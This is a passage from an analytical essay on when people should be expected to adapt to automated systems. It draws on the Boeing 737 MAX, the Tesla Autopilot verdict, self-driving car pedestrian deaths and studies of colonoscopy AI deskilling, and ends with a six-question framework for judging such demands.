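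Boeing relied on pilots to step in if MCAS misfired. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had assumed that pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action (NTSB, quoted in Shepardson, 2019), but the crews' responses didn't fit that assumption. A false sensor reading also sets off other alarms, which add to the pilots' workload, and Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to the misfire and the alarms together before the aircraft entered service, according to Aerospace America.

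In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, although federal guidelines assume a response within four. Business Jet Traveler takes these figures from a 2020 report by the majority staff of a US House committee, and adds that Boeing withheld the result from regulators and customers, though it had no legal duty to share it. Boeing also failed to disclose that an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the pilots Boeing expected to handle a malfunction were largely unaware that MCAS existed.

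Knowing about the system wasn't enough either. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, but the aircraft was going too fast for them to adjust the trim by hand, so they switched it back on (AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*).

Boeing wanted less training, whereas critics of training usually describe a company that offers a course instead of fixing its product. According to AirInsight, Boeing had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if regulators required simulator sessions for pilots moving from the previous model. Openly asking pilots to adapt would have cost Boeing money, so it had a reason to present the new aircraft as one they already knew how to fly.

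The remedy followed the order of duties, but it came rather late. Shepardson reports that, after the redesign, MCAS could not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Comparing the two sensors the aircraft already carried would have been an easy precaution in the original design. Regulators also required simulator training before pilots could fly the MAX again. In a recommendation printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), the NTSB had asked for design changes, procedures "and/or training requirements, where needed", without ranking them.

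Some members of Congress at first blamed the foreign crews' training. After an 18-month investigation with access to Boeing's internal documents, the House committee's majority staff instead blamed the engineers' "faulty technical assumptions", management's lack of transparency and weak oversight by regulators (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). A user blamed at work for a chatbot's mistake will seldom have anyone investigating on her behalf.

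### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Autopilot was a "level 2" system, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla argued that no such system could have prevented the crash. It also pointed out that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

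The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). These two measures are the first two steps of the safety order. The plaintiffs also argued that the name "Autopilot" misled drivers about what the car could do. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

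Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, which implies the jury valued the whole harm at about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial (Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*).

McGee doesn't fit Elish's idea very well. He had a steering wheel, a brake and a clear view of the road until he looked away, so giving him most of the responsibility seems reasonable. But the jury rejected the inference that the design was fine because the driver was careless. Drivers who have watched a car steer itself for hundreds of hours will sometimes stop paying attention, and a manufacturer can plan for that.

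An injured driver would have fared very differently under the same split, as Marquette University Law School points out. In most states, someone who bears more than half the responsibility for an accident can't recover anything from the other side. With $10 million of harm and the jury's percentages, the outcomes would be as follows.

| Who was hurt | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| A bystander | $3.3 million |
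| The driver, in a state that only reduces damages by the driver's share | $3.3 million |
| The driver, in most states | Nothing |

Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the cars' own drivers. A maker can therefore bear a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash and still owe the driver's family nothing. This makes the financial pressure to fix the design weaker than the headline figure suggests.

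The case isn't over. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). A cap based on Tesla's share of the compensation would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The attorneys general argue that very large awards discourage useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March, but its sponsor could bring it back. Tesla has settled other Autopilot cases, including one that Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported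 in September.

### Pedestrians and self-driving cars

McGee chose to buy and use the car. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of a self-driving company, proposed asking pedestrians, who had made no such choice, to adapt. He argued that developers shouldn't have to build cars that could cope with someone crossing the road on a pogo stick, and that governments and companies should instead ask pedestrians to behave lawfully and considerately. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected that the cars' supporters had promised to make the roads safer for people as they are, and were now asking those people to change.

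Ng's idea has some merit. Pedestrians already learn not to step out in front of buses, and if self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, pedestrians will share in the benefit. Nyholm and Jilles Smids have similarly suggested that human drivers might have to accept devices such as speed limiters so that they mix more safely with automated cars. But a driver agrees to conditions when she gets a licence. A four-year-old or a person with dementia can't learn new rules for crossing the street, and neither can avoid streets altogether.

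That same year, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona, away from any crossing. Under Ng's rule, she was the one who behaved unpredictably. According to Elish, investigators found that the car's software had misclassified her and that the Volvo's built-in automatic braking was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. If it had been on, it would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charging the safety driver. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

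Campaigns to teach people about self-driving cars are harmless and may help, but a company shouldn't be able to rely on them when it tests whether its cars are safe enough. Some people have always crossed in the wrong place, so the company should assume that some still will.

### Can people go back?

Nyholm's condition that an adaptation should be reversible is hard to check in advance. Some of the best evidence so far comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

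Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021, after which the examination date determined whether the AI was used. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the introduction, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, the doctors missed adenomas in 60 more patients per thousand.

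AI may not have eroded the doctors' skill at detecting precancerous growths. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mostly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients off their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, as opposed to changing their habits. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce.

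Another of the study's figures is hard to explain by lost skill alone. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. Since AI raises detection by about eight points in randomised trials, something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. The cause could be workload or less careful doctors. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials may exaggerate the benefit, because the doctors in them also got used to AI and did worse without it.

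The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study can't show whether they would have recovered. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

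| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, but using it on other days | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | Not measured |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | Not measured | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | Not measured | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, which would reconcile the two studies. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Researchers in Japan also found no loss of skill, though they urge caution in their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). A 2026 review, *Augmentation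 or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

So the doctors can probably go back to working without AI, but nobody could have guaranteed that when the AI was introduced, and the patients who would be harmed by a mistake had no say. A hospital can continue to do some examinations without AI and track the results. If detection in those examinations falls and stays low, the hospital will at least know before a cyberattack or power cut makes the AI unavailable.

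### Six questions

These arguments and cases suggest six things to ask before expecting people to adapt. The table applies them to four demands from earlier sections.

| Question | Writing a clear brief for a chatbot | Changing one's accent for a phone line | Tensing harder to control a muscle interface | Relearning a system after a forced update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the maker remove the need at reasonable cost? | Wording tricks, yes. Deciding what she wants, no | Largely, by training on more voices | Yes, by changing one setting | Partly, by avoiding new errors |
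| Who gains and who pays? | The user, mostly, on both counts | The company saves money, and some callers pay | The wearer pays, and gains only if she needs the exercise | The maker saves on old versions, and users may gain later |
| Can those affected learn it? | Most can | Some can't, and it is tiring | It depends on their strength | Usually, if someone tells them what changed |
| Can they refuse or go back? | Yes, by doing the task themselves | Only if a person or a keypad is available | Yes, if they can change the setting | Often not |
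| Can they still correct the system? | Yes, in the next message | Hardly, if it mishears the correction too | Only if they know the setting exists | Only if the maker acts on complaints |
| Who answers for failure? | Usually the user | In practice, the caller who gives up | The clinic or maker that chose the setting | Often the user who trusted the old version |

The phone line does badly on nearly every question. Asking callers to change their accent is defensible for a few weeks while the company fixes the fault, and only if they can press a key to reach a person. Asking people to write a clear brief is mostly fair, as long as the maker keeps removing the need for tricks.

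The muscle interface shows why nobody should simply add up the answers. In a rehabilitation device, the effort is the treatment, so it can be fair to ask the patient for it even though the first question alone would suggest sparing her, since the engineer can easily do so. The patient should know that the device is making her work harder on purpose, and she should be able to reduce the effort it requires on a bad day.

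The fifth question matters more than its place in the list suggests. People who have adapted so thoroughly that they no longer notice a system's mistakes can't report them, so the maker loses one of the best ways to learn about those mistakes. This is one reason "aligning humans to AI" shouldn't come to mean compliance.

A harder conflict arises when one group's right to refuse harms another group. Suppose an AI tool helps doctors spot skin cancer. Each year, doctors using the old version miss 20 cancers in patients with dark skin. A new version reduces that to 4, but it has unfamiliar weaknesses on light skin that doctors need two months to learn. During those months, they miss 8 cancers in patients with light skin that they would have caught before.

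The doctors didn't ask for the update, and much of what they worked to learn about the old version may no longer apply. Their patients with light skin bear a risk and get nothing in return. On the fourth question, then, the doctors should be able to keep the old version. But if they do, patients with dark skin, who never had a choice between versions, will continue to be worse off for the doctors' convenience.

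The update should go ahead. Even in its first year it prevents 16 missed cancers and causes 8, and after that it causes none. But those 8 aren't acceptable if the developer can avoid them. It could show doctors examples of the new mistakes before the switch, and run both versions for two months so that a second doctor checks any case on which the versions disagree. The developer should pay for that checking, because it chose the timing and built the version that needs it. If it skips the checking to save money and a doctor misses a cancer that the old version would have caught, the developer should take most of the blame.
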